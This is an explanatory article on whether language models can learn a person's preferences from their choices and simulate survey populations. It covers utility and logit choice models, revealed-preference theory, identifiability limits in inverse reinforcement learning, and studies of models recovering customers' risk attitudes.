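# Can language models learn a person's preferences from choices and model what populations believe?

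## Preferences, choices, beliefs and the ways to score a model of them

A large language model is a program trained on very large quantities of text to predict the next word. Much of that text records what people want, buy, believe and argue about, and researchers have begun to use these programs to model people. They study whether a language model can infer a person's preferences from their choices, and how well it can answer questions that researchers would otherwise have to ask a population or particular people in it.

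*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first question by having language models act as a flight-booking assistant. The assistant must recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller without being told what the traveller cares about. In the paper's example, the first three flights are a two-stop journey of 10 hours 15 minutes for 100 dollars, a nonstop flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for 750 dollars, and a one-stop flight in between for 370 dollars. The assistant recommends the cheapest, but the traveller replies that this is wrong and takes the nonstop flight. In the next round, the assistant recommends the fastest flight, although another takes only 15 minutes longer and costs 80 dollars less, and the traveller agrees.

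The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether AI models can estimate what a population believes. Its researchers had the models answer poll questions in place of members of the American public and compared the results with those of real polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

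### What people want, think and do

A preference is a person's ranking of options, shown by which one they would take. A choice is taking one option from a particular set on a particular occasion. Observers can see the choice but have to infer the preference. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference, as opposed to one the person states.

A utility function turns a preference into arithmetic: it gives each option a number, so that preferred options get higher numbers. In the flight task each flight is a list of four features (departure time, duration, stops and price), and each traveller has a weight for every feature, from −1 for a strong liking for low values to +1 for a strong liking for high ones. The utility of a flight is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

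$$U(\text{flight}) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \text{weight}_k \times \text{feature}_k$$

This example compares two flights on price and duration alone, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Flight A is cheap and slow (price 0.2, duration 0.8), and flight B is expensive and fast (price 0.9, duration 0.1). A traveller with a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration scores A at −0.60 and B at −0.95, and so chooses A. If the weights are swapped, A scores −0.90 and B scores −0.55, so the traveller chooses B.

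Real people do not always choose the option with the highest utility. Most work in this area therefore adds a logit choice rule, in which people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of each option's utility. A multiplier on utility sets how consistent the person is. The first traveller takes flight A about 59% of the time with a multiplier of 1 and about 97% of the time with a multiplier of 10. The same preference can produce different choices, which is one of several reasons choices are imperfect evidence of preferences.

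A belief is the probability a person gives to a statement about the world, for instance that unemployment will rise next year. An opinion is a person's view on a matter with no agreed correct answer, such as whether the government should spend more on the unemployed. Pollsters ask about both. An assistant can also have beliefs in this technical sense. In the flight task, they are the probabilities it gives to the different sets of weights the traveller might have.

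### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the logit choice rule. If the tokens "1", "2" and "3" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and every other token scores far lower, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A researcher can read these probabilities directly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) does this with the numbers of the three flights. Otherwise the researcher can take the most probable answer, or have the program draw answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. The choice between these two methods matters a good deal for polls. If a model gives "yes"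 a probability of 70%, taking the most probable answer produces "yes" every time, while drawing at random produces it about seven times in ten.

There are two ways to give a model information about people. In-context learning puts examples in the prompt, such as the assistant's record of the traveller's earlier flights. The model's weights (the numbers that govern its computations) do not change, so in a new conversation without that record, the model no longer has the information. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen dataset, which changes the weights. The model predicts the next word of each example, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. Most chat models have already gone through one such stage, instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests.

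### Recovery, prediction and the model's own preferences

The traveller in the illustration chose the fastest flight in both rounds, and it was also the most expensive each time. Travellers in the task may prefer high or low values of any feature, even price, so the two choices fit equally well with a person who wants short flights and a person who wants expensive ones. An assistant that settled on the wrong explanation would keep predicting correctly as long as faster flights cost more, but would fail when a fast, cheap flight appeared.

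A model of a person's preferences can be scored on prediction, which means naming the person's next choice, or on recovery, which means finding the preference that produced the choices. A recovered preference should carry over to situations unlike those already seen. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, built their test around this distinction. They generated choices from a utility function with known parameters, gave the language model only the choices, and asked it for recommendations in new problems, where they could calculate the best option exactly. They also estimated which parameters would best explain the recommendations. Without known parameters, researchers can check predictions but can't check whether the model recovered the true preference.

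Tsvilodub and colleagues make a related point about how the assistant reaches a recommendation. An ideal assistant uses its beliefs about the traveller to assign probabilities to the three flights, then uses those probabilities to recommend one. Different beliefs can lead to the same probabilities, and different probabilities can lead to the same recommendation, so a correct recommendation is weak evidence of correct beliefs.

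A separate line of research measures what models themselves prefer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the scores behind the answer tokens to test whether the model's choices conform to the axioms of utility theory. Neither study bears on whether a model can learn what a particular person wants.

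The two subjects are connected because a model with little evidence about a person falls back on a default. When Kim and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT no past choices, it recommended investments that maximised the expected return, as if the customer did not mind risk. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a similar default in the flight task, where models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. If a customer's preferences happen to match the default, such a model appears to have learned them. A fair test has to include people with different preferences and check that the recommendations change from one person to the next.

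Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that the actions of both humans and machines may reflect limited planning, habit or error as well as preferences. An analysis that assumes perfect choice will therefore count errors as preferences. In their experiments, they give models personas, which are prompt descriptions of a character to act as, and then estimate the preferences and errors together.

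### Four ways of being right

A surrogate is a model that answers in place of a person or a group. It may be a silicon sample, which collects a model's answers under many personas, or a digital twin, which simulates one real person from that person's earlier answers. In either case there are four levels at which it can be right:

- the individual answer: the surrogate gives the answer that this person gave;
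- the population average: the surrogate's overall result, which pollsters call the topline, matches that of the population;
- the spread: simulated answers differ from one another as much as human answers do, and in the same pattern;
- the treatment effect: when an experimenter shows one randomly chosen group something that another group does not see, the simulated groups differ in the same direction and by the same amount as the human ones.

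Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Suppose 70% of people answer yes when asked whether they support a proposal, and a model predicts yes for everyone. It is right about 70% of individuals, but its topline is 100%, which is 30 points too high, and its answers have no spread. Suppose also that 75% of people answer yes after reading an argument for the proposal. The argument's true effect is 5 points, but the model predicts an effect of zero because its answer is yes in both cases.

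A second model predicts yes for 70% of the people who did not read the argument and 75% of those who did, but picks them at random. Its topline, spread and treatment effect are correct. Yet it is right about only 58% of the people who did not read the argument (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), fewer than the model that always predicts yes. A third model also picks at random, but predicts yes for 50% and 55% of the two groups. It is less accurate than the second model on individuals and its topline is 20 points off, but its treatment effect is exactly right.

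| Surrogate | Individuals right | Topline | Spread (standard deviation) | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 70% | 0.46 | +5 points |
| Yes for everyone | 70% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Yes at random for 70%, or 75% after the argument | 58% | 70% | 0.46 | +5 points |
| Yes at random for 50%, or 55% after the argument | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | +5 points |

The first three columns of results are for people who did not read the argument.

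*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) gives a general form of the second case. Shuffling any set of simulated answers to a question among the respondents leaves the average and the spread unchanged but removes the match with individuals. The paper's data also include a real case of the levels moving in opposite directions. Fine-tuning a model on people's earlier answers widened the typical spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the average distance between simulated and human question averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

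Language models that simulate human participants can get the direction of a treatment effect right but its size wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) substituted models for people in an experiment on rating the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility rating from an AI. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, recommends language models for learning the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but ordinary statistical models for reproducing distributions and correlations.

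Which level matters depends on the use. An estimate of national support for a policy needs a correct average but not correct predictions for each person, whereas a product that claims to simulate a named customer must predict that customer's answers correctly. Ahn and colleagues examined 52 empirical papers that used surrogate predictions and found that 35 tested only population averages, 11 tested the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each person's answers across several questions.

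### Three common scores

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between simulated and real figures, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\text{simulated}_i - \text{real}_i|$$

Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, illustrate average absolute error with an invented survey on smoking. The survey puts daily smokers at 15% when the true figure is 9%, occasional smokers at 8% instead of 3%, former smokers at 19% instead of 22%, and people who never smoked at 55% instead of 63%. The errors are +6, +5, −3 and −8. Because they add up to zero, the measure ignores their signs and averages their sizes, which gives 5.5 points. The errors in real surveys of people give a sense of scale. Mercer and Lau compared online samples with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, and found an average absolute error of 2.6 points for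 panels recruited by random sampling and 5.8 for samples of volunteers.

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose three people answer 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. One model predicts 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and another predicts 4 for everyone. Both have a mean absolute error of 1.33, but only the first puts the people in the right order, with a correlation of 1. The second model's correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary. Correlation doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are, so the first model gets a perfect correlation even though its predictions cover only a quarter of the true range.

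Questions differ in their average answers, so a model that predicts each question's average for every respondent can reach a high correlation across questions without distinguishing between respondents. To test whether a surrogate distinguishes people, Ahn and colleagues recommend computing the correlation separately for each question. A higher match rate doesn't always come with a higher correlation. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) lists both for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. On health spending, the simulated respondents matched 70% of people's answers, with a correlation of 0.36. On spending to improve conditions for Black Americans, they matched 64%, with a correlation of 0.67.

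Test-retest accuracy is how closely people match their own earlier answers when asked again. If someone answers ten yes-or-no questions twice and gives the same answer to eight, their test-retest accuracy is 80%. For scales, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, divides the gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. A 5 followed by a 6 on a seven-point scale therefore scores 0.83. The dataset's participants averaged 81.72%. Researchers use test-retest accuracy as a ceiling for a model's accuracy, and often divide the model's accuracy by it. A model that matches six of the ten answers above has a normalised accuracy of 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

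A high normalised score is easy to misread. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, a model that always predicts yes and is right 70% of the time gets a normalised score of 87.5% (70/80). A model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If each person answered yes at random with a probability of 70%, they would match their own earlier answers only 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes would be right 70% of the time.

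## What choices can and cannot reveal about preferences

These scores all compare a prediction with an answer that someone gave. To recover a preference, a researcher also needs a theory of how preferences lead to choices. Economists start with a theory that assumes only that a person's choices are consistent with each other.

### What consistency means

Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea, and always wants more of both. One week a coffee costs 2 dollars and a tea costs 1 dollar, and the shopper buys four coffees and one tea for 9 dollars. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one coffee and four teas, again for 9 dollars. In each week, the basket bought in the other week would have cost only 6 dollars. The two purchases therefore imply that the shopper prefers each basket to the other, which no fixed preference can explain.

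Economists say a basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, as ruling out cycles, which are sequences of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The coffee and tea purchases form a cycle of two.

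*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a common measure of how consistent a shopper's purchases are, the critical cost efficiency index. The researcher counts a rejected basket as evidence only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction at which no cycle remains. Fully consistent purchases score 1. The coffee and tea shopper scores 0.67, because each rejected basket cost two thirds of the money spent.

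In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that consistency is all that utility maximisation requires. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that explains every one of them and gives more utility to larger baskets. Write $x^t$ for the basket bought on occasion $t$ and $p^t$ for the prices. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of occasions,

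$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of basket $t$, and $\lambda^t$ converts dollars into utility on that occasion. The final product is how much more basket $s$ would have cost than basket $t$ at the prices of occasion $t$. A computer can check these inequalities quickly, and any solution yields a utility for every possible basket, including those the shopper never bought:

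$$U(x) = \min_t \left[ u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right]$$

The theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but there may be many. Suppose the shopper had bought the same two baskets with the prices swapped, so that the coffee-heavy basket was bought in the week of cheap coffee. The shopper would then have spent 6 dollars each week, when the other basket cost 9. These purchases satisfy GARP. With both values of $\lambda$ set to 1, the inequalities require only that the utilities of the two baskets differ by no more than 3, so the shopper may prefer either basket or like them equally.

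Even this depends on assuming that the shopper wants more. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function fits any set of purchases, because someone indifferent between all baskets could buy any of them.

### Strong preferences and careful choices

As a formula, the logit choice rule gives option $a$ the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, U(b))}$$

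Here $\beta$ is the multiplier that sets how consistent the person is. For two options, the rule reduces to a statement about the odds:

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,[U(A) - U(B)]$$

In the flight task, $\beta$ multiplies every weight, so the choice probabilities depend only on the products. A traveller with weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration and a $\beta$ of 1 chooses from any set of flights with the same probabilities as a traveller with weights of −0.1 and −0.05 and a $\beta$ of 10. No number of choices could therefore show that the first traveller cares more about price and duration but chooses less carefully.

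Choices do determine the ratio of the weights. Both travellers care twice as much about price as about duration, and an assistant that has learned this ratio can recommend the right flight to either. But it could not determine from their choices which of them would mind more about losing the last cheap seat.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) derives the same logit rule without assuming that people choose carelessly. In the economic version, people always take the option that is best for them, but the researcher does not see everything they like about it. If the hidden part of utility follows a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, choices look random to the researcher in exactly the way the rule describes. A low $\beta$ may therefore mean that the person pays little attention, or that the data leave out something the person cares about.

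When a choice has later consequences, its value to a person also depends on two unknowns, what they expect to follow from it and how much they discount the future. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from such behaviour. A reward function is a utility function over situations and actions. Rawat and Rust explain that, both in this field and in economics, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a person might make the same investment because they dislike risk or because they dislike disappointment.

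The method can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also explain why economists want to know people's preferences as well as predict their behaviour. Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax had varied little, so past behaviour alone gave little basis for predicting the effect of a tax cut. Economists estimated what car buyers wanted and used that to calculate how they would respond to a cut.

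### One behaviour, opposite goals

The logit rule assumes that people are at least roughly rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer could learn about a person without knowing how rational that person is.

They first separate what a person wants from how the person pursues it. A reward function $R$ describes the person's goals. A planner $p$, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases, turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer already knows the behaviour $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help. The task is to find the true planner and reward function among all the pairs for which $p(R) = \pi$.

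The next step is that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For any goal, there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores the goal altogether. Take a traveller who always books the cheapest flight. This behaviour fits:

- a rational traveller who wants to save money, $(p, R)$;
- an anti-rational traveller who wants to spend as much as possible and always picks the worst option by that standard, $(-p, -R)$;
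- a traveller who has no goal and books the cheapest flight as a fixed routine, $(p_\pi, 0)$.

The planner $-p$ responds to any reward function as $p$ would respond to the negative of that function. Given $-R$, it behaves the same as $p$ given $R$, because the two minus signs cancel.

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The routine without a goal is hardly more complicated than the behaviour, and the anti-rational pair needs only two extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives no good reason to reject either.

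Their last premise is that the true pair is considerably more complicated than the simplest one, because it has to specify every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of each such effect.

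Armstrong and Mindermann offer this premise as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and Occam's razor would then favour it. But the problem of the anti-rational traveller does not depend on the premise. The extra minus signs make that explanation only slightly more complex, and a different programming language could make it the simpler one.

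An observer who doesn't know what a person believes faces a similar problem, even if the person is rational. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing with great confidence. She may want to win the money and think her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. Her call is consistent with both goals, though they are opposites. An observer could watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who judge others this way are already making large assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and think people often agree about each other's motives because they share them.

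### Assumptions about how people err

Researchers who have replied to this argument accept that inference needs assumptions and ask which ones are enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried also assuming either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

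They tested these assumptions on 12 kinds of simulated agent that moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and it inferred where the rewards were. They scored the network by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred map.

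Networks that assumed perfect agents scored 67% on average, and those that assumed the logit rule scored 80%. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards raised the average to 90%, and learning it from a near-optimal starting point gave 86%. The version with neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start scored 3%, so it almost entirely failed to recover the agents' rewards, yet it was better at predicting behaviour. In new mazes, it predicted 72% of the perfect agents' moves, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start.

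When an exact model of planning correctly described how the agents chose, it did better than any learned model. It scored 98% on perfect agents but only 9% on agents that chose by the logit rule. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites further evidence that a wrong theory of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the theory improves.

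Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built specific human failings into the theory. Their agents follow the logit rule, but they may hold false beliefs, and they may discount the future hyperbolically. A reward that is $d$ steps away then counts for only a fraction of its value:

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

The constant $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. Someone who discounts in this way may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but then take the 100 dollars on day 30. A naive agent does not foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated agent does and may plan around it.

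Ignoring this bias can reverse the inferred preference. In an invented example, a walker values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut at 6, and $k$ is 1. The short route passes the donut shop after three steps and reaches the café after four. A detour avoids the shop and reaches the café after five steps.

| Where the walker is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At home, short route | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 |
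| At the door of the donut shop | 6/1 = 6.0 | 10/2 = 5.0 |
| At home, detour | – | 10/6 = 1.7 |

The walker prefers the café when at home but the donut when at the door of the shop. A sophisticated walker foresees this change and takes the detour to avoid the shop, because the café meal is worth more than the donut even with the longer walk. If the walker goes out on three days and roadworks close the detour on two of them, the walker ends up with two donuts and one café meal.

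An observer who knows nothing about temptation sees odds of two to one in favour of donuts. Using the logit rule with $\beta$ equal to 1, the observer infers that the donut's utility is higher by ln 2, or about 0.7. In fact the café's utility is higher by 4. The observer has to dismiss the detour as a random error, although it is the best evidence of what the walker wants. An assistant that relied on the estimate would order donuts for next week, whereas the walker, choosing in advance, would order the café meal.

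Evans and colleagues avoid this error by estimating everything together. Their program considers many combinations $\theta$ of utilities, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh each by how well it explains the actions:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The researchers gave the program three episodes similar to the walker's, with two visits to a donut shop and one to a café by a longer route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The program can also account for false beliefs. If the longer route leads past a noodle shop that has closed, the agent may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

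The researchers had no true preference to check against, so they compared these results with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. That range includes an even split, so it is weak evidence that people correct for temptation. Another experiment gives clearer support. The researchers showed 120 people an agent who had already gone to the café twice, and then either gave in at the donut shop or took the long way round. The participants rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

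Even when the type of bias is known, a person's choices may not reveal their preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, showed that the behaviour of agents such as hyperbolic discounters does not, in general, reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best course of action for them. The answer from Evans and colleagues' program depends partly on its prior assumptions. When they lowered the prior probability of very random behaviour, the probability of a preference for the café rose above 0.59.

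### The theory of the chooser in language models

A language model that infers preferences from choices also relies on assumptions about how people choose, although nobody wrote them into it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for these assumptions by having models predict people's choices and infer people's preferences from choices.

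To test prediction, the researchers used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a dataset of human decisions between gambles. In a typical problem, a person chooses between 5 dollars for certain and a 50% chance of 10 dollars. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The models predicted what a participant would choose, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). The researchers compared the predictions with the real choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

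To test inference, the researchers adapted an earlier psychology experiment in which participants saw 47 choices between groups of items and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. Choosing X over A and B together is stronger evidence than taking X when nothing else was on offer. In one version the items were sweets. In another they were electric shocks, and choosing one shock over two is weak evidence of which shock the person minds least. The language models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking.

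The table gives the correlations for answers with written reasoning.

| Model | Predictions and real choices | Predictions and expected value | Inferences and people's inferences, sweets | Inferences and people's inferences, shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
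| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the expected value rule, so all these models predicted more rational behaviour than people showed. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to the human participants' choices.

Part of the gap comes from the form of the answers. When the models reasoned in writing, they gave the same answer each time a problem was repeated, so the researchers collected only one answer per problem. Each prediction was therefore all or nothing, like those of the expected value rule, while the human results were proportions. But the pattern persisted, with slightly lower correlations, when the researchers asked the models what percentage of people would choose each gamble.

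Without written reasoning, the predictions were noisier and didn't closely match either people's choices or expected value. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value dropped to 0.28, and with real choices to 0.48. The researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best-fitting theory suggested that the model sometimes weighed the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

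The inferences about preferences also matched a rational theory in which people choose by the logit rule and an observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the utilities that would explain a choice. For sweets, the theory's ranking had a correlation of about 0.95 with GPT-4o's and 0.98 with people's. People do not choose very rationally themselves, but in this task they interpreted others' choices as if they were rational. With shocks, people departed further from the theory, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with theirs (0.87) than with the theory's (0.74 or less).

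These high correlations measure agreement with human observers. The choosers in the 47 examples had no known utilities, so the experiment cannot show that either people or models recovered a true preference. The examples also contained no sign of temptation or false belief. Participants in Evans and colleagues' experiments, who could see a donut shop on the way to the café, did take these into account. A model could therefore match people's judgments about the sweets and still misjudge what the walker in those experiments prefers.

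Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may be one cause of the assumed rationality, since editing removes logical errors from books and articles and makes people's thinking look more orderly. They ran the inference experiments in April and May 2024, and later models may behave differently. Across the five models they tested, the correlation with expected value rose from 0.57 for the smallest to 0.94 for GPT-4o, while the correlation with real choices never exceeded 0.64.

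## Recovering a person's attitude to risk from choices in the prompt

The choosers' utilities in Liu and colleagues' experiments were unknown, so nobody could check whether the models had found their true preferences. Kim and colleagues made this check possible by using imaginary customers with known preferences. The language model saw a customer's past investments in its prompt and advised the customer on new ones.

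The April 2026 version of the study tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The first version, from January 2024, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old. But it also put real people's choices in the prompt, so some of its results are worth comparing with the newer ones.

### The investment task

In each problem, the customer divides 100 points between two assets. Only one asset will pay out, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. In an example from the 2024 instructions, each point in asset A returns 0.5 dollars and each point in asset B returns 0.9 dollars. A customer who puts all 100 points in B gets either 90 dollars or nothing, an average of 45. A customer who puts about 64 points in A and 36 in B gets about 32 dollars whichever asset pays. The choice among these two splits and those between them depends on the customer's attitude to risk.

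Problems are easier to compare by the price of a dollar in each state. In the example, a dollar costs 2 points in A's state and 1.11 points in B's, so the price ratio is 1.8. An even split here means buying the same number of dollars in both states, which removes all risk.

Kim and colleagues work in three steps, which they call simulate, recommend and evaluate. They first fix a customer's parameters and calculate the customer's best split for each of a series of budgets. They then give the model a history of 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of these splits and ask it to recommend a split for each of 25 new problems, repeating this 30 times because the model's answers vary. Finally, they score the advice by comparing the recommendations with the customer's best splits, and score recovery by estimating which parameters would make the recommendations optimal. They run the procedure for a grid of customers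 with different parameters.

### Risk aversion and disappointment aversion

Two parameters describe a customer. The first, $\rho$, measures ordinary risk aversion. It governs how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the customer gets richer:

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho} - 1}{1-\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, every dollar is worth the same, so the customer cares only about the average return. When $\rho$ is 0.5, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with 100 dollars as to someone with 25.

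The second parameter, $\beta$, comes from a theory that the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991. In this theory, people judge each outcome of a gamble against what the gamble as a whole is worth to them, and they give extra weight to outcomes that fall short. When there are only two outcomes, the worse one is always the disappointing one, so the utility of holding $x_1$ dollars in one state and a smaller amount $x_2$ in the other is

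$$U = \frac{1}{2+\beta}\, u(x_1) + \frac{1+\beta}{2+\beta}\, u(x_2)$$

If $\beta$ is 0, each outcome has a weight of 50%, as in standard expected utility. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the worse outcome has a weight of about 55%. A customer with a negative $\beta$ seeks elation and gives the better outcome extra weight.

The best split follows from a simple condition: moving one more point from one asset to the other must bring no gain. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the prices of a dollar in the two states. A point buys $1/p_1$ dollars in the first state, and each of them adds $x_1^{-\rho}$ to $u$. The same holds for the second state, except that the weight there is larger by a factor of $1+\beta$. At the best split, therefore,

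$$\frac{x_1^{-\rho}}{p_1} = (1+\beta)\,\frac{x_2^{-\rho}}{p_2}$$

Collecting the holdings on one side and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{x_1}{x_2} = \frac{\ln(p_2/p_1) - \ln(1+\beta)}{\rho}$$

The larger holding is in the state where dollars are cheaper. If $\beta$ is above 0 and the price ratio is no higher than $1+\beta$, the formula no longer gives a larger first holding. The customer then holds the same amount in both states, because the bargain is too small to make up for the possible disappointment. So $\beta$ creates a range of prices in which the split does not change, and $\rho$ governs how strongly it responds to prices outside that range.

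Two customers with different attitudes to risk can make the same choice. At a price ratio of 2, a customer with a $\beta$ of 0.2 and a $\rho$ of 0.5 holds $(2/1.2)^2$, or about 2.8, times as much in the cheaper state as in the more expensive one. A customer with no disappointment aversion and a $\rho$ of about 0.68 chooses the same ratio at that price, but the two choose differently at other prices.

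| Price ratio | β = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 | β = 0, ρ ≈ 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 11.1 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |

An observer who saw only problems with a price ratio of 2 could not tell these customers apart, however many choices they made. But two uneven splits at different price ratios are enough to identify both parameters, as long as the customer makes no errors. In the formula, the logarithm of the ratio of the holdings is a straight line in the logarithm of the price ratio, with a slope of $1/\rho$. When the price ratio doubles, the first customer's holdings go from 2.8:1 to 11.1:1, so the slope is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.5. Substituting $\rho$ into the formula then gives $\beta$. Five varied choices will usually be enough to identify both parameters for such a customer.

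### What the language models picked up

For a typical customer, the error in the recommendations was below 5% after only five past choices, and increasing the number to 125 brought little further improvement.

Recovery was less complete, because the parameters behind GPT-5's recommendations followed the customers' risk aversion but $\beta$ stayed near zero. GPT-5's advice to a customer who hates disappointment should therefore look much like the last column of the table. GPT-5 would suggest a small gamble when the customer wants none, and too cautious a split when one asset is a great bargain.

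The customer loses very little from this mistake, which helps to explain how low errors and poor recovery can go together. Suppose the first customer in the table follows the second customer's preferences. Measured by the certain payment that the first customer would find just as good as the gamble, the loss is about 0.5% at a price ratio of 1.15 and about 0.7% at a ratio of 4. A test that measured only the customer's satisfaction could easily miss the model's error about their preferences.

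Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not show the same pattern of learning as GPT-5, so a finding about how one model learns about disappointment may not hold for another.

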